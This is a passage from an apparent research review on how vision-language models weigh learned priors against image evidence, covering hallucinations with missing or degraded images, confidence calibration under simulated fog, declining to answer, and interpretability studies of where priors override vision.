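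In at least one case, training seems to have set how much weight a model gave the image and the instruction, regardless of how reliable either was at the time. Xie and Alanwar tested OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. In a scene that allowed ten different tasks, it carried out the task named in the instruction in 97% of trials. In another set of scenes, where the arrangement of objects had always indicated the task during training, it followed a new instruction in at most 1% of trials, even though the sentence was just as legible. It did equally well at its usual task in those scenes when the instruction was gibberish. A second robot model, π₀.₅, still followed the new instruction in 28% of trials.

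### Images that contradict stored knowledge

The theory of hallucination is mainly about priors, which Barua and colleagues tested less than the other parts of Bayes' rule because they varied only the evidence. They did estimate a separate weight for the prior, which Bayes' rule requires to be 1. In three models, the weight was close to that. In Qwen3.5 it was only 0.53 to 0.66, so this model relied on its prior too little, whereas the strong-prior account of hallucination describes relying on it too much. But Qwen3.5's priors on these questions were mostly weak. A stronger test would use questions on which models have firm expectations.

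In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied what they call prior strength separately from visual evidence. They asked whether an object was in a picture after telling the model "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain" that it was not, and they made the object easier to see by cropping the picture around it. In four InternVL2.5 models, firmer statements increased false denials and closer crops reduced them. The two effects were largely separate, as an additive rule would predict. But a user's statement is part of the input, so it is better described as evidence from an unreliable source than as a prior. A model that follows it may be deferring to the user.

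*Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pictures edited to contradict what they already knew, such as a blue strawberry or a fly bigger than a strawberry. Three models of about 7 billion parameters correctly answered over 80% of questions about the picture itself, such as "What color is this strawberry?", so they usually followed the image over the prior. But the image also swayed their answers about strawberries in general. Asked what colour most strawberries are, the models were right 84% to 87% of the time with an ordinary picture and only 38% to 47% with an altered one. They trusted the input too much, since a single blue strawberry is very weak evidence about the colour of most strawberries.

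Golovanevsky and colleagues also decoded the answer each layer would have given. When they showed LLaVA-NeXT a blue strawberry and asked about most strawberries, red gained probability in the middle and later layers, then gave way to blue near the end. They recorded the difference in internal activity between questions about "this" object and questions about "most" objects. Adding that difference back into the model switched an average of 92.5% of colour answers from the usual colour to the one in the picture. These models therefore have an internal control on how much the image counts, and the wording of the question sets it. The experiment did not test whether image quality also sets it, as it would if the control worked like precision.

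Harder scenes give a model's prior more chances to override the image. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 4,500 questions about unusual but possible scenes. In one, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum. When asked what he wrote, most of the models tested gave the correct total, 114. Because priors differ between models, the researchers first asked each model every question without the image and treated its answer as its prior. They then counted how often the model gave the same wrong answer with the image present.

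GPT-5.5 kept its wrong answer on 26% of these questions, Gemini 3 Flash on 29% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30%. Rates for 21 open models ranged from 30% to 72%. Ma and colleagues conclude that scale doesn't solve the problem, but in their overall figures the rate mostly falls as models get larger. In the InternVL3.5 family, for example, it dropped from 52% at 2 billion parameters to 30% at 38 billion.

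The strongest models' errors were far from random. GPT-5.5 was right on 70% of the questions and kept its no-image answer on 26%, leaving 4% for the other two options. It therefore fell back on its prior in about 86% of its errors. An observer who couldn't read the number on the board would reasonably do the same. The rate alone doesn't show whether a model missed the crucial detail or registered it but gave its prior more weight.

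Ma and colleagues also measured how much the image raised the log-odds of the correct answer, which is close to how Barua's group measures image evidence. In Qwen3-VL-8B the average gain was 10.6, which multiplies the odds by about 40,000, yet the model kept its wrong answer on 43% of the questions. The gain varied widely from question to question. Larger models had more questions with very large gains, but no fewer with almost no gain.

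A second experiment by Xie and Alanwar comes closest to varying a real prior and the image together. They recoloured objects in photographs, such as making a banana purple, then faded the colour of the whole picture in steps. Some questions asked for the colour of "the banana" and others for the colour of "the object", so only the first kind invoked the expectation of yellow. At full colour, naming the object made the six models 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the colour shown, a relative drop of 6% to 12%. At the fourth level of fading, the relative drop was 10% to 36%, and it was larger than at full colour in five of the six models.

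The prior's pull increased as the evidence weakened, as predictive processing implies, but a prior of fixed strength would produce the same pattern. Suppose that naming the banana always cuts the odds of answering "purple" by a quarter. A model that would otherwise have answered "purple" 75% of the time would then do so 69% of the time, a relative loss of 8%. If fading the photograph had already lowered that rate to 25%, naming the banana would lower it to 20%, a relative loss of 20%. Xie and Alanwar also tried to predict the answers from each model's own prior and evidence, but the prediction failed a check on objects with no usual colour, so they could not say how close the models came to the ideal.

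## Measuring whether a model registers that its evidence is weak

A model can rely less on a blurred image without its output showing that the image has become useless. To test whether the output shows this, researchers have to damage images by known amounts and record the model's answers, its confidence, and whether it declines to answer. Several groups did this in 2026, mostly with small open-weight models.

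### Fog measured in metres

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added artificial fog to 1,000 everyday photographs. They set its density by the visibility, *V*, the distance at which the contrast of a black object falls to 2%. The fraction of an object's light that gets through the fog from a distance *z* is

$$t = e^{-3.912\,z/V}$$

and the pale grey of the fog replaces the rest. A typical point in the photographs was about 14 metres from the camera, according to a program that estimates depth. From there, 42% of the light gets through at a visibility of 62.5 metres, but only 3% at 15.6 metres.

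The researchers used eight levels of fog, halving the visibility at each level from 250 metres to 1.95 metres. After adding the fog, they drew a red box around one object so that the box stayed visible. They then asked five models with 2 to 5 billion parameters which of four things was inside the box. They chose the three incorrect answers so that always guessing the most common object would score only 29%, against 25% for random guessing.

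They took four measurements for each question. The first was accuracy. The second was internal confidence, the probability the model gave its preferred option divided by the total probability it gave all four answer options. The third was stated confidence, a number from 0 to 100 that the model wrote after its answer. For the fourth, they repeated the question with an extra option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", and recorded how often the model chose it.

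To compare the readings, they found the visibility at which each one had moved half-way from its value on clear photographs to the value it should reach with no evidence (25% for accuracy and confidence). The blind-spot width is then

$$W = \log_{10}\frac{V_{\text{accuracy}}}{V_{\text{confidence}}}$$

*W* is 0 if accuracy and confidence fall together, and 1 if confidence falls only when the fog is ten times as dense. Qwen3-VL-2B was right on 99% of the clear photographs, so the half-way point for its accuracy was 62%, which it reached at 12.4 metres. Its confidence started at 100%, so the half-way point was 62.5%, but confidence was still 81% in the densest fog, at 1.95 metres. *W* is therefore at least log₁₀(12.4/1.95), or 0.80.

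| Model | Accuracy, clear | Accuracy, 1.95 m | Internal confidence, 1.95 m | Stated confidence, 1.95 m | *W*, internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 99% | 25% | 81% | 90% | at least 0.80 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 98% | 24% | 68% | 93% | at least 0.86 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 96% | 29% | 79% | 100% | at least 0.83 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 99% | 31% | 84% | 61% | at least 0.79 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 85% | 25% | 38% | none given | 0.07 |

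Denser fog would probably not have closed the gap. When the researchers replaced the photograph with a plain grey rectangle, the four confident models were as sure as they had been at 1.95 metres. They are far too sure when they have no evidence, the same fault that the light-switch example revealed in darkness. The experiment doesn't show why. A model might have a strong expectation about what red boxes contain, or it might be biased towards one letter, such as B, whatever the option says.

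SmolVLM2 was the exception. Its confidence fell along with its accuracy, but it was too low even on clear photographs, where its confidence was 70% and its accuracy was 85%. The blind-spot width doesn't detect this kind of error, because it measures when confidence falls and not whether it is too high or too low throughout.

Real fog is less even than simulated fog, and the estimated distances may be wrong. If they are all wrong by the same factor, *W* stays the same, because both visibilities change by that factor. A more serious gap is that nobody has tested people on these pictures. Still, the wide range of fog was needed to find the problem. The five fog levels in ImageNet-C, a standard set of image corruptions, correspond to visibilities of about 110 to 55 metres, where all five models stayed within five percentage points of their accuracy on clear photographs.

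### Giving the model a way to decline

However, when the four confident models were allowed to decline, they chose "I cannot tell" on 85% to 97% of the questions at a visibility of 7.8 metres. Their rate of declining reached its half-way point slightly before their accuracy did (*W* between −0.21 and −0.06). But at 15.6 metres, Qwen3-VL-4B declined 64% of the questions, even though it answered 74% correctly when it had to choose. So on at least 38% of the questions, it declined when it would otherwise have answered correctly, though some of those answers would have been lucky guesses.

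So these models have some information about how clear the image is. It affects their output when one of the options describes the problem, but it doesn't lower their confidence much when they have to name the object. In predictive processing, a single quantity, precision, should affect both the judgment of clarity and the confidence about the object. The volunteers in Dijkstra's experiments showed a similar mismatch between what they knew about their own bias and how sure they felt.

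A model's decision to decline can also depend directly on its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B was less likely to answer when its confidence was low, with a threshold of about 39%. The much smaller Gemma-4-E2B declined practically every question in the densest fog, but when it had to answer there, its confidence averaged 79%. It can't have followed such a rule in the fog, at least not using that confidence.

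The wording of the option to decline matters for some models. When Fauzan and Surya replaced it with "I don't know", the share of questions that Qwen3-VL-2B declined at 7.8 metres fell from 85% to 53%, while Gemma-4-E2B's share hardly changed. SmolVLM2 chose the longer option on 96% of the clear photographs, so the option was not a useful measure for that model. Changing the request for a confidence rating did not help. Even when told to give a low number if the image was too unclear, Qwen3-VL-2B gave an average confidence of 96% in the densest fog.

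Yes-or-no questions again failed to reveal the problem. When asked whether the boxed object was a bus, for example, the confident models answered "no" almost every time in dense fog and hardly ever chose the option to decline. "No" may have meant only that no bus was visible. Either way, such questions are a poor test of whether a model registers that its evidence is weak.

A high rate of declining does not by itself show that a model has detected a problem with the image. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) used undamaged images but added an instruction telling models to abstain if the answer was uncertain or not visible. With the instruction, Qwen3-VL-8B went from declining none of the questions to declining 32% on one benchmark and 56% on another. The instruction made the model more reluctant to answer, but the model was still processing the image, since the image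 influenced the first word of its refusals.

Researchers therefore need to test answerable and unanswerable versions of the same question. In one example from *TRAPSBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro got both versions wrong. It was asked which colour was on top of the first die in a video of tumbling dice. It declined to answer when the video showed the colour, and confidently answered "blue" when the video did not.

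Larger models have also often answered when they should have declined. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), GPT-5 declined 4.9% of the unanswerable questions in a modified version of MMMU, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2%. A more forceful instruction raised these rates to 37.2% and 41.5%. Newer models may do better. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) provides a rare comparison with people, who declined about 98% of the items whose sources of evidence conflicted most. No model declined more than 82% of these items, and models also declined too often on items that people almost always answered.

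### Stated and internal confidence

A confidence rating helps someone decide which answers to check only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

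*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared two models' stated and internal confidence on 100 food photographs. The study simulated six problems common in phone pictures, including motion blur, glare and low light, at three levels each. Internal confidence was the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. In Qwen2-VL-2B, internal confidence usually scored above 0.9, while stated confidence usually scored close to 0.5 and averaged between 87% and 90% in every condition. The other model, SmolVLM, gave a readable confidence number in only one of five pilot attempts.

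Some of these scores rest on very few errors. Qwen2-VL-2B was right on 99 of the 100 clear photographs, so that comparison depends on a single wrong answer. Severe glare is a better test because it produced 13 errors. There, internal confidence scored 0.91 and stated confidence 0.69, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped slightly.

A follow-up paper, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), suggests that internal confidence improves with model size. It compared versions of Qwen2-VL with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, both compressed to four bits per parameter. The average score for internal confidence was 0.80 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger, while the score for stated confidence rose only from 0.61 to 0.69. Compressing the 2-billion-parameter model reduced its accuracy by less than two percentage points but lowered its internal confidence score from 0.95 to 0.80.

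The larger model's internal confidence was good enough to decide when it should answer. Ferdous set each model's confidence threshold so that it answered 90% of the questions about clear photographs, then applied the same threshold to the damaged ones. In the darkest photographs, the larger model answered only 39% of the questions, all correctly. The smaller model answered 48% and got about one in eight of those wrong. The failure to register weak evidence in the fog study may therefore be partly a weakness of small models. But the two tests differ in difficulty, because the larger model could still identify 80% of the foods in the darkest photographs, whereas the densest fog left nothing to identify.

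Uncompressed Qwen2-VL-2B was right on 22% of the darkest photographs in the first study and 60% in the second, although both applied the same darkening. The second study deliberately accepted bare answers that ignored the requested format, so some of the apparent failures in the first may have been formatting errors.

AUROC does not detect every fault. When no evidence remains, right answers are lucky guesses, and even an ideal observer would score 0.5. In the fog study, the score for Qwen3-VL-2B's internal confidence fell from 0.98 at 62.5 metres to 0.89 at 15.6 metres and 0.53 at 1.95 metres. The last score is close to what an ideal observer would get with no evidence. The fault at 1.95 metres is that the model's confidence was 81% when it should have been about 25%.

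Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, detects that fault but misses another. A model that is always 90% sure and is right 90% of the time has no calibration error, yet its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, so researchers need both measures. Stated confidence may also be uninformative in large models. *Knowing When Not to Answer* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave uniformly high confidence ratings on the modified MMMU, whether or not the questions had answers.

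### Answers that outlast the image

Some researchers damage an image and check whether the model's answer changes. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) randomly deleted image vectors before the language model received them. Their main test was POPE, a set of questions about whether a given object is in a photograph. Deleting 75% of the vectors lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about 3%, and two larger models showed no steady decline.

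These models were using the photographs, because their accuracy fell to roughly chance without an image. But images contain a lot of repetition. A bus covers many patches, and the encoder mixes information between patches before any vectors are deleted, so a quarter of the vectors may be plenty. A stable answer can therefore mean that the model still has enough evidence.

Removing the object itself is a sharper test. When Lan and colleagues blacked out the exact shape of the object in question, Qwen3-VL-8B still answered that it was present 94% of the time, compared with 99% before. That may be reasonable, since a silhouette of a dog is fair evidence of a dog. When they replaced the object with something unrelated, six models still reported the original object in 27% to 63% of cases, which is harder to justify. The log-odds of "yes" fell after each of these changes even when the answer stayed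 the same, which makes log-odds a more sensitive measure than accuracy.

Lan and colleagues also added "unknown" as a third option. The table shows how often two models chose "unknown" and how accurate they were on the ordinary yes-or-no version.

| Image | Gemma-3-12B: "unknown" | Gemma-3-12B: accuracy | Qwen3-VL-32B: "unknown" | Qwen3-VL-32B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3% | 94% | 1% | 96% |
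| 75% blacked out | 9% | 80% | 5% | 81% |
| Mostly random noise | 78% | 54% | 81% | 60% |
| No image | 0% | 57% | 0% | 50% |

In the first three rows, both models sensibly answer when the image is still clear enough and mostly choose "unknown" when noise has brought them close to guessing. Without an image they are also guessing, but they never choose "unknown". Perhaps a noisy image produces vectors that a model has learned to associate with unclear pictures, while an absent image produces no vectors. That would explain why a model can pass a test with damaged images and still produce mirages. The other five models rarely chose "unknown" in any condition.

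Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used a stricter test of stability. They blurred each image in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects were unrecognisable, and counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every step:

$$C = \prod_{i=1}^{7} \mathbb{1}[A_i = A_0]$$

Here *A*₀ is the answer to the sharp image and *A*ᵢ is the answer at blur level *i*. Each factor is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. A model that guessed at random on a yes-or-no question would match at all seven blur levels only once in 128 attempts, so the test excludes most accidental matches. Across twelve benchmarks, the answer stayed the same at every blur level for 32% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers, 29% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's and 48% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's.

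On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, about half of the answers stayed the same even at the strongest blur. These answers were 93% correct, while accuracy over all the questions fell from 93% to 57%. An unchanged answer is right at the strongest blur exactly when it was right on the sharp image, so the accuracy of these answers was bound to stay high. Zhou and colleagues take the result as a sign that the benchmark rewards answers that don't depend on visual detail. However, a model that answers "no" whenever it can't see the object would produce much the same result, because its answer would never change on questions about absent objects. The small models in the fog study did answer "no" almost every time.

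A model's explanation sometimes changes even when its answer doesn't. When asked what some cows were eating, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept answering "hay" (the correct answer was "grains") as the picture became blurrier, but its reasons shifted from what was visible to what cows usually eat. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a stable answer can be justified if enough evidence survives the blur. Researchers need to measure the evidence itself to check whether it does.

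### Measuring four things on the same question

Together, these methods make it possible to separate a model's prior, the strength of its evidence, the weight it gives that evidence and whether it registers that the evidence is weak. A researcher would choose questions with known answers and measure each model's log-odds of the correct answer over a wrong one:

1. For the prior, ask the question without an image, then with a blank one, keeping the wording the same. Swap the order of the answers and average the results, so that a preference for the first option cancels out.
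2. For the strength of the visual evidence, add the image at several levels of damage and subtract the prior each time.
3. For the integration weights, add a passage that supports the wrong answer, measure it alone and with the image, and fit the two-weight rule.
4. For awareness of weak evidence, record internal confidence, stated confidence and the use of an option to decline, at every level of damage and on clear images. Compare them with accuracy.

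Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, did most of the first three steps on 2,000 questions, using a blank grey image to measure the prior. They also asked each question with the answers in both orders, to estimate and correct for the noise that may have lowered the weights found by Barua and colleagues. They checked the correction on noisy simulated models with true weights of 0.7 and 1.6. Ordinary regression gave 0.45 and 1.20, while the corrected method gave 0.70 and 1.64. In four real models, the corrected weights were still below one, at 0.59 to 0.90 for images and 0.61 to 0.78 for text. Models therefore seem to discount each source when they have both.

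Basavaraj and Chandel also checked whether a model that seemed to trust the text was instead following a prior. If a photograph shows a dog, the accompanying document describes a cat, and the model answers "cat", it may have followed the document, or it may favour "cat" in any case. They therefore paired each such case with its reverse, a photograph of a cat with a document that describes a dog. A model that answers "cat" both times is following neither source consistently. Depending on the model, 28% to 41% of the pairs received the same answer both times.

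The second step measures only the evidence that reaches the answer, and more may be available inside the model. Zhou and colleagues trained small classifiers to read a number from a model's internal activity as it counted things in edited pictures, such as the legs of a three-legged ostrich. In about half of the cases where Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrongly gave the usual number, a classifier at at least one intermediate layer had favoured the correct one. When measured evidence is low, the model may therefore have detected a detail but failed to use it.

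The tests should also vary the type of damage. Uniform blur or missing patches may leave the crucial detail intact, so some tests should remove or replace that detail directly. Others should omit the image, since the "unknown" results show that models can respond to noise but not to missing input. All the damage in these experiments was artificial, so a sample of photographs taken in fog or bad light would be a useful check.

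### Two models with the same score

Two hypothetical models show why the separate measurements are worth making. Suppose a benchmark asks questions about photographs, each with two possible answers. Half of the photographs are clear and have no caption. The other half show scenes in fog, with 10 metres of visibility, and have captions that name the wrong answer. Models A and B both answer correctly on every clear photograph and incorrectly on every foggy one, so each scores 50%.

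The table gives the average log-odds of the correct answer for each combination of inputs. Negative numbers favour the wrong answer.

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Clear photograph | +3.5 | +3.5 |
| Foggy photograph | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| Caption | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Clear photograph and caption | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Foggy photograph and caption | −3.0 | −2.5 |

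Both models have the same prior, which gives the correct answer a probability of 38%. With that prior subtracted, a clear photograph provides evidence of 4.0 to both models, while a foggy one provides only 0.5 to Model A but 2.0 to Model B. Model B is therefore much better at extracting information from foggy photographs.

This doesn't help Model B because the model gives the image less weight when there is a caption. Clearing the fog raises Model B's log-odds by 2.0 without a caption but by only 1.0 with one, so the image's weight falls to 0.5. For Model A, the increase is 3.5 in both cases, so the image's weight stays at 1. Both models give the caption a weight of 1.

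Comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy can also reveal overconfidence that its average log-odds do not show. On foggy photographs without captions, Model B is right 88% of the time, and its average confidence is 88%. Model A's average confidence is 90%, but it is right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Its log-odds for the correct answer are +2.2 on half of the photographs and −2.2 on the other half, so they average zero. A model that registered the lack of evidence would also average about zero, but its log-odds would be near zero on every photograph. If Model A's accuracy falls half-way at 25 metres and its confidence at 5 metres, its blind-spot width is 0.70. If Model B's accuracy and confidence both fall half-way at 5 metres, its width is zero.

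The two models therefore need different fixes. Removing the captions would raise Model B's accuracy on the foggy photographs from zero to 88%. It would raise Model A's only to 50%, and Model A's confidence in its guesses would still be 90%. Model A needs clearer photographs or the option to answer "the image is too unclear". If it chose that option on most of the foggy photographs, as four of the models in the fog study did, a user could avoid many of its errors even if its confidence never changed.

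## Why training leaves models answering from the question alone

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed and colleagues argue that training on large numbers of pictures does little to teach a model to notice when the evidence is missing. The usual loss is nearly the same whether a model uses the image or ignores it, and it doesn't measure answers about missing images at all.

### What the image is worth to the loss

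The loss is a model's average logarithmic penalty per answer. In an invented data set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about X-rays, "yes" and "no" are equally common overall, and the X-ray always settles the answer. The wording alone makes one answer 95% likely in 800 of the questions and gives no clue in the other 200. The table shows the lowest average penalty that each of three kinds of model could reach.

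| Model | Penalty, 800 predictable questions | Penalty, 200 others | Overall penalty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the X-ray perfectly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Uses only the wording | 0.199 | 0.693 | 0.297 | 86% |
| Uses neither | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 50% |

The wording alone therefore achieves more than half of the possible improvement. The remaining 0.297 is the conditional mutual information between the answer *A* and the image *V*, given the question *Q*:

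$$I(A;V\mid Q) = H(A\mid Q) - H(A\mid Q,V)$$

*H* is the entropy, here the average penalty for someone who knows what is after the bar and assigns the correct probabilities. In the example, *H*(*A* | *Q*) is 0.297 and *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) is zero.

Ahmed and colleagues prove that this quantity equals the difference in loss between the best model that uses the image and the best model that ignores it. If the question's wording made every answer 99% likely, the difference would be only 0.056.

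The proof concerns the lowest losses that models could reach, and Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show which model training will produce. Training would normally reduce a difference as large as 0.297. Ahmed and colleagues also argue that training favours the text, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the proof. In their account, the language model is already good at predicting text when it first receives images, so it quickly accounts for most of the answers and leaves little error for the image side to learn from.

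To measure how much images help, the researchers gave five commercial and open models 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks, with and without the images. On average, the image raised accuracy by 77 percentage points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, but by only one point on the expert medical questions of MedXpertQA-MM. If the argument explains mirages, models should be more willing to answer without the image when it adds less. This was broadly the case, as the models attempted 39% of the DocVQA questions without the image and 80% of the medical ones. However, the relationship almost vanished among questions of the same format, with correlations of −0.07 for multiple-choice questions and −0.05 for open-ended ones. Models may just be more willing to answer when they have options to choose from. The test questions also may not resemble the models' training data.

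### Filling in a missing image

The second proposition starts from the fact that ordinary training data pairs each question about an image with the right image, so the loss doesn't depend on what a model does when the image is missing. Two models could give identical answers throughout training, yet when a scan is missing, one could ask for it while the other describes a scan it never received. This follows logically for any training set that always supplies the right image. GPT-5's training set was an exception, because OpenAI included requests with the images removed.

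A model still has to produce something when the image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it imputes the image, a term from statistics for replacing a missing value with a plausible one:

$$p(a\mid q,\varnothing) = \sum_v p(a\mid q,v)\,\hat p(v\mid q) \;\approx\; p(a\mid q,v^{*})$$

Here ∅ marks the missing image, p̂(*v* | *q*) is the probability the model assigns to each image *v* given the question *q*, and *v*\* is the most likely image. The sum averages over all possible images, while the approximation on the right uses only *v*\*.

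Averaging over the possible images can give a very different level of confidence from imagining only the most likely one. Suppose someone asks what tissue a slide shows but forgets to attach the slide. The model assigns kidney a probability of 40%, heart muscle 35% and liver 25%, and any of the three slides would settle the question. If the model averages over them, it answers "kidney" with 40% confidence, as an ideal observer would. If it imagines only the kidney slide and answers from that, it answers "kidney" with nearly 100% confidence. The woman in the dark hallway made this mistake when she pictured the light switch where she expected it and treated the mental picture as something she had glimpsed.

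So imputation can explain overconfidence only if the model fills in one image and then treats that guess as an image it was given. That models do this is a hypothesis, and there is some evidence against its simplest version, in which the model always fills in the single most likely image. When Asadi's group asked Gemini-3-Pro about the same missing images 200 times each, the diagnoses varied, but under this version they should have stayed the same.

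Ordinary text generation offers a simpler explanation. A model might give "kidney" a probability of 0.40, select it by chance, and then write the rest of the answer to fit. The result would read like a confident description even though the model had never represented a slide. A researcher could test this by checking the probability of the first word that names a tissue. In this example, it should be close to 1 if the model has filled in the most likely slide, and about 0.4 if it has averaged over the possible slides.

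Asadi and colleagues also observed that models given no image often describe one that would support their chosen answer, without mentioning the clues in the text. This may mean that the model chooses the answer first and then invents an image to support it, which is the reverse of imputation. But a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show the order of events inside it.

There is better evidence that ordinary training encourages mirages. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on questions that all came with the right image. Its mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 45% to 96%, while its accuracy on valid images improved from 49% to 56%. But the answers in this training had a median length of three tokens, and just telling the original model to answer directly raised its mirage rate to 90%. Some of the increase may therefore come from learning to give short answers,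 which leave no room to mention a problem. Ahmed and colleagues used their argument to build a training method that adds blank and wrong images to the data and teaches the model to decline to answer when it gets one.

### Text shortcuts and false internal images

If a model imputes an image, its internal activity should contain some trace of that image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for related traces in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They studied answers that the models gave with the image present but might have given without it.

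The researchers took questions from three benchmarks, had GPT-4o-mini reword each one in four ways, and collected answers with and without the image. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model replied that it could not tell without the image. When different wordings of one question produced both labels, they kept one answer of each kind as a pair. Both answers in a pair concern the same image and almost the same question, so the label cannot be inferred from the topic.

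They then trained simple classifiers to predict the label from the model's internal activity. The table shows how accurate the classifiers were on these pairs when they used the running state that each layer reads and updates. Guessing would score 50%.

| What the classifier used | Ovis, VQA-RAD | Ovis, all three benchmarks | Qwen, VQA-RAD | Qwen, all three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity with the image, linear classifier | 75% | 72% | 72% | 61% |
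| Activity with the image, small neural network | 72% | 73% | 72% | 60% |
| Change in activity when the image is removed | 97% | 92% | 96% | 77% |
| Words of the answer only | 62% | 65% | 59% | 52% |

The scores in the third row are less impressive than they look, because that classifier used the run without the image, and that run also helps determine the label. A fairer comparison is between the first and last rows, where internal activity predicts the label 7 to 13 percentage points better than the words of the answer do.

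The labels are weak because a model that gives the same answer with and without a scan may have ignored the scan, or it may have used a scan that supported the same answer.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In the first, the question's wording suggests an answer and the model uses no visual information. In the second, the model forms a false internal image and answers from it, much as Ahmed and colleagues suppose. Cleaning up the wording of training questions might fix the first kind but would leave the second.

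Their evidence comes mainly from VQA-RAD, the questions about medical scans, where the labels were usually easiest to predict. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the mirage-like answers on VQA-RAD were to questions that a person would need the image to answer, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. Compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?", reading the question lowered the probability that Ovis gave the correct answer by about a third on VQA-RAD, but more than tripled it on MMMU-Pro. The text of the VQA-RAD questions therefore seems to offer few shortcuts to the answer.

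This doesn't show that the model formed a false image, since a model that habitually answers "yes" will say that a scan shows pneumonia without representing a lung. For the other two benchmarks, Ben-Levi and colleagues trained separate classifiers on questions that needed the image and questions that did not. If these questions involved different mechanisms, separating them should have made the labels easier to predict, but accuracy stayed at about 60%, which also counts against the proposal. They present the split as a hypothesis and did not test whether a mirage about pneumonia produces activity like that produced by a real X-ray of pneumonia.

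### Where a prior overrides the picture

A model that gives the usual answer about an unusual picture may still have registered the unusual detail. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested this in ten models with pictures such as a blue banana. They measured how much each model's internal state differed between the blue banana and an ordinary one. The difference was about as large when the model wrongly answered "yellow" as when it answered "blue", and the ratio of the two ranged from 0.81 to 1.20 across the models. A simple classifier could also read the colour from activity a tenth of the way through the network about equally well in both cases, so the colour had reached the language model even when the answer was wrong.

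Another of their main findings is weaker. Across seven models, those that followed the picture more often tended to have a larger gap between the two colours' scores at the final layer (a correlation of 0.85). Those scores determine the answer, so a strong correlation is almost guaranteed.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how common such errors are for questions about an object's colour, material or shape. Their classifier found the necessary evidence inside the model in 84% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, with conservative lower bounds of 78% and 61%. The classifier had help that the models did not, including a box marking the object and a list of possible attributes, so it may have found information that a model could not easily use. But it was detecting something useful, since increasing the model's attention to the object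 corrected errors twice as often where the classifier had found evidence as where it had not.

In *FADE* (2026), Guo, Tang and colleagues tried to find the source of the prior. Each layer of a language model has an attention component, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward component, which processes each position separately and is thought to store much of the model's factual knowledge. The researchers measured how far each component moved LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores towards the right answer on 50 questions about whether an object was in a photograph.

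| Component | 40 right answers | 10 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Feed-forward, layers 16 to 22 | +8.4 | −3.5 |
| Feed-forward, all other layers | −6.7 | +1.5 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that attention gathers visual evidence, while the feed-forward components in layers 16 to 22 supply a language prior that can override it. Ten wrong answers are weak evidence for that conclusion. The same layers also pushed hardest towards the right answer when the model was right, so they may be where the model settles on an answer, whatever its basis. The last row, calculated from the totals they report, also fits their account poorly. The other feed-forward layers pushed against the correct answer when the model was right and slightly towards it when the model was wrong.

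In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested five models on pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and reached a different conclusion. They disabled between 2.5% and 4.8% of the attention heads, the separate units that make up attention. When they then asked what colour a strawberry usually is, 68% to 96% of the previously correct answers switched to the colour in the picture. When they asked about the strawberry in the picture, disabling the same heads changed at most 7.5% of answers. These models followed the picture by default and needed a few attention heads in the later layers to answer from the prior instead. The feed-forward components mostly amplified the result.

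Both studies may be right about their own cases. Lietzow's questions asked for general knowledge, so the prior gave the correct answer, whereas in Guo's wrong answers the prior interfered. It is too early to say that language priors come from one type of component. Neither study directly explains mirages, because a model without an image has no visual evidence to override.

### The search for a precision signal

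A model can represent that a banana in an image is blue without representing how reliable the image is. An internal precision signal would have to track image quality regardless of what the image showed. Changing the signal should also change how much the image influences the model's answer and how confident the model is in that answer.

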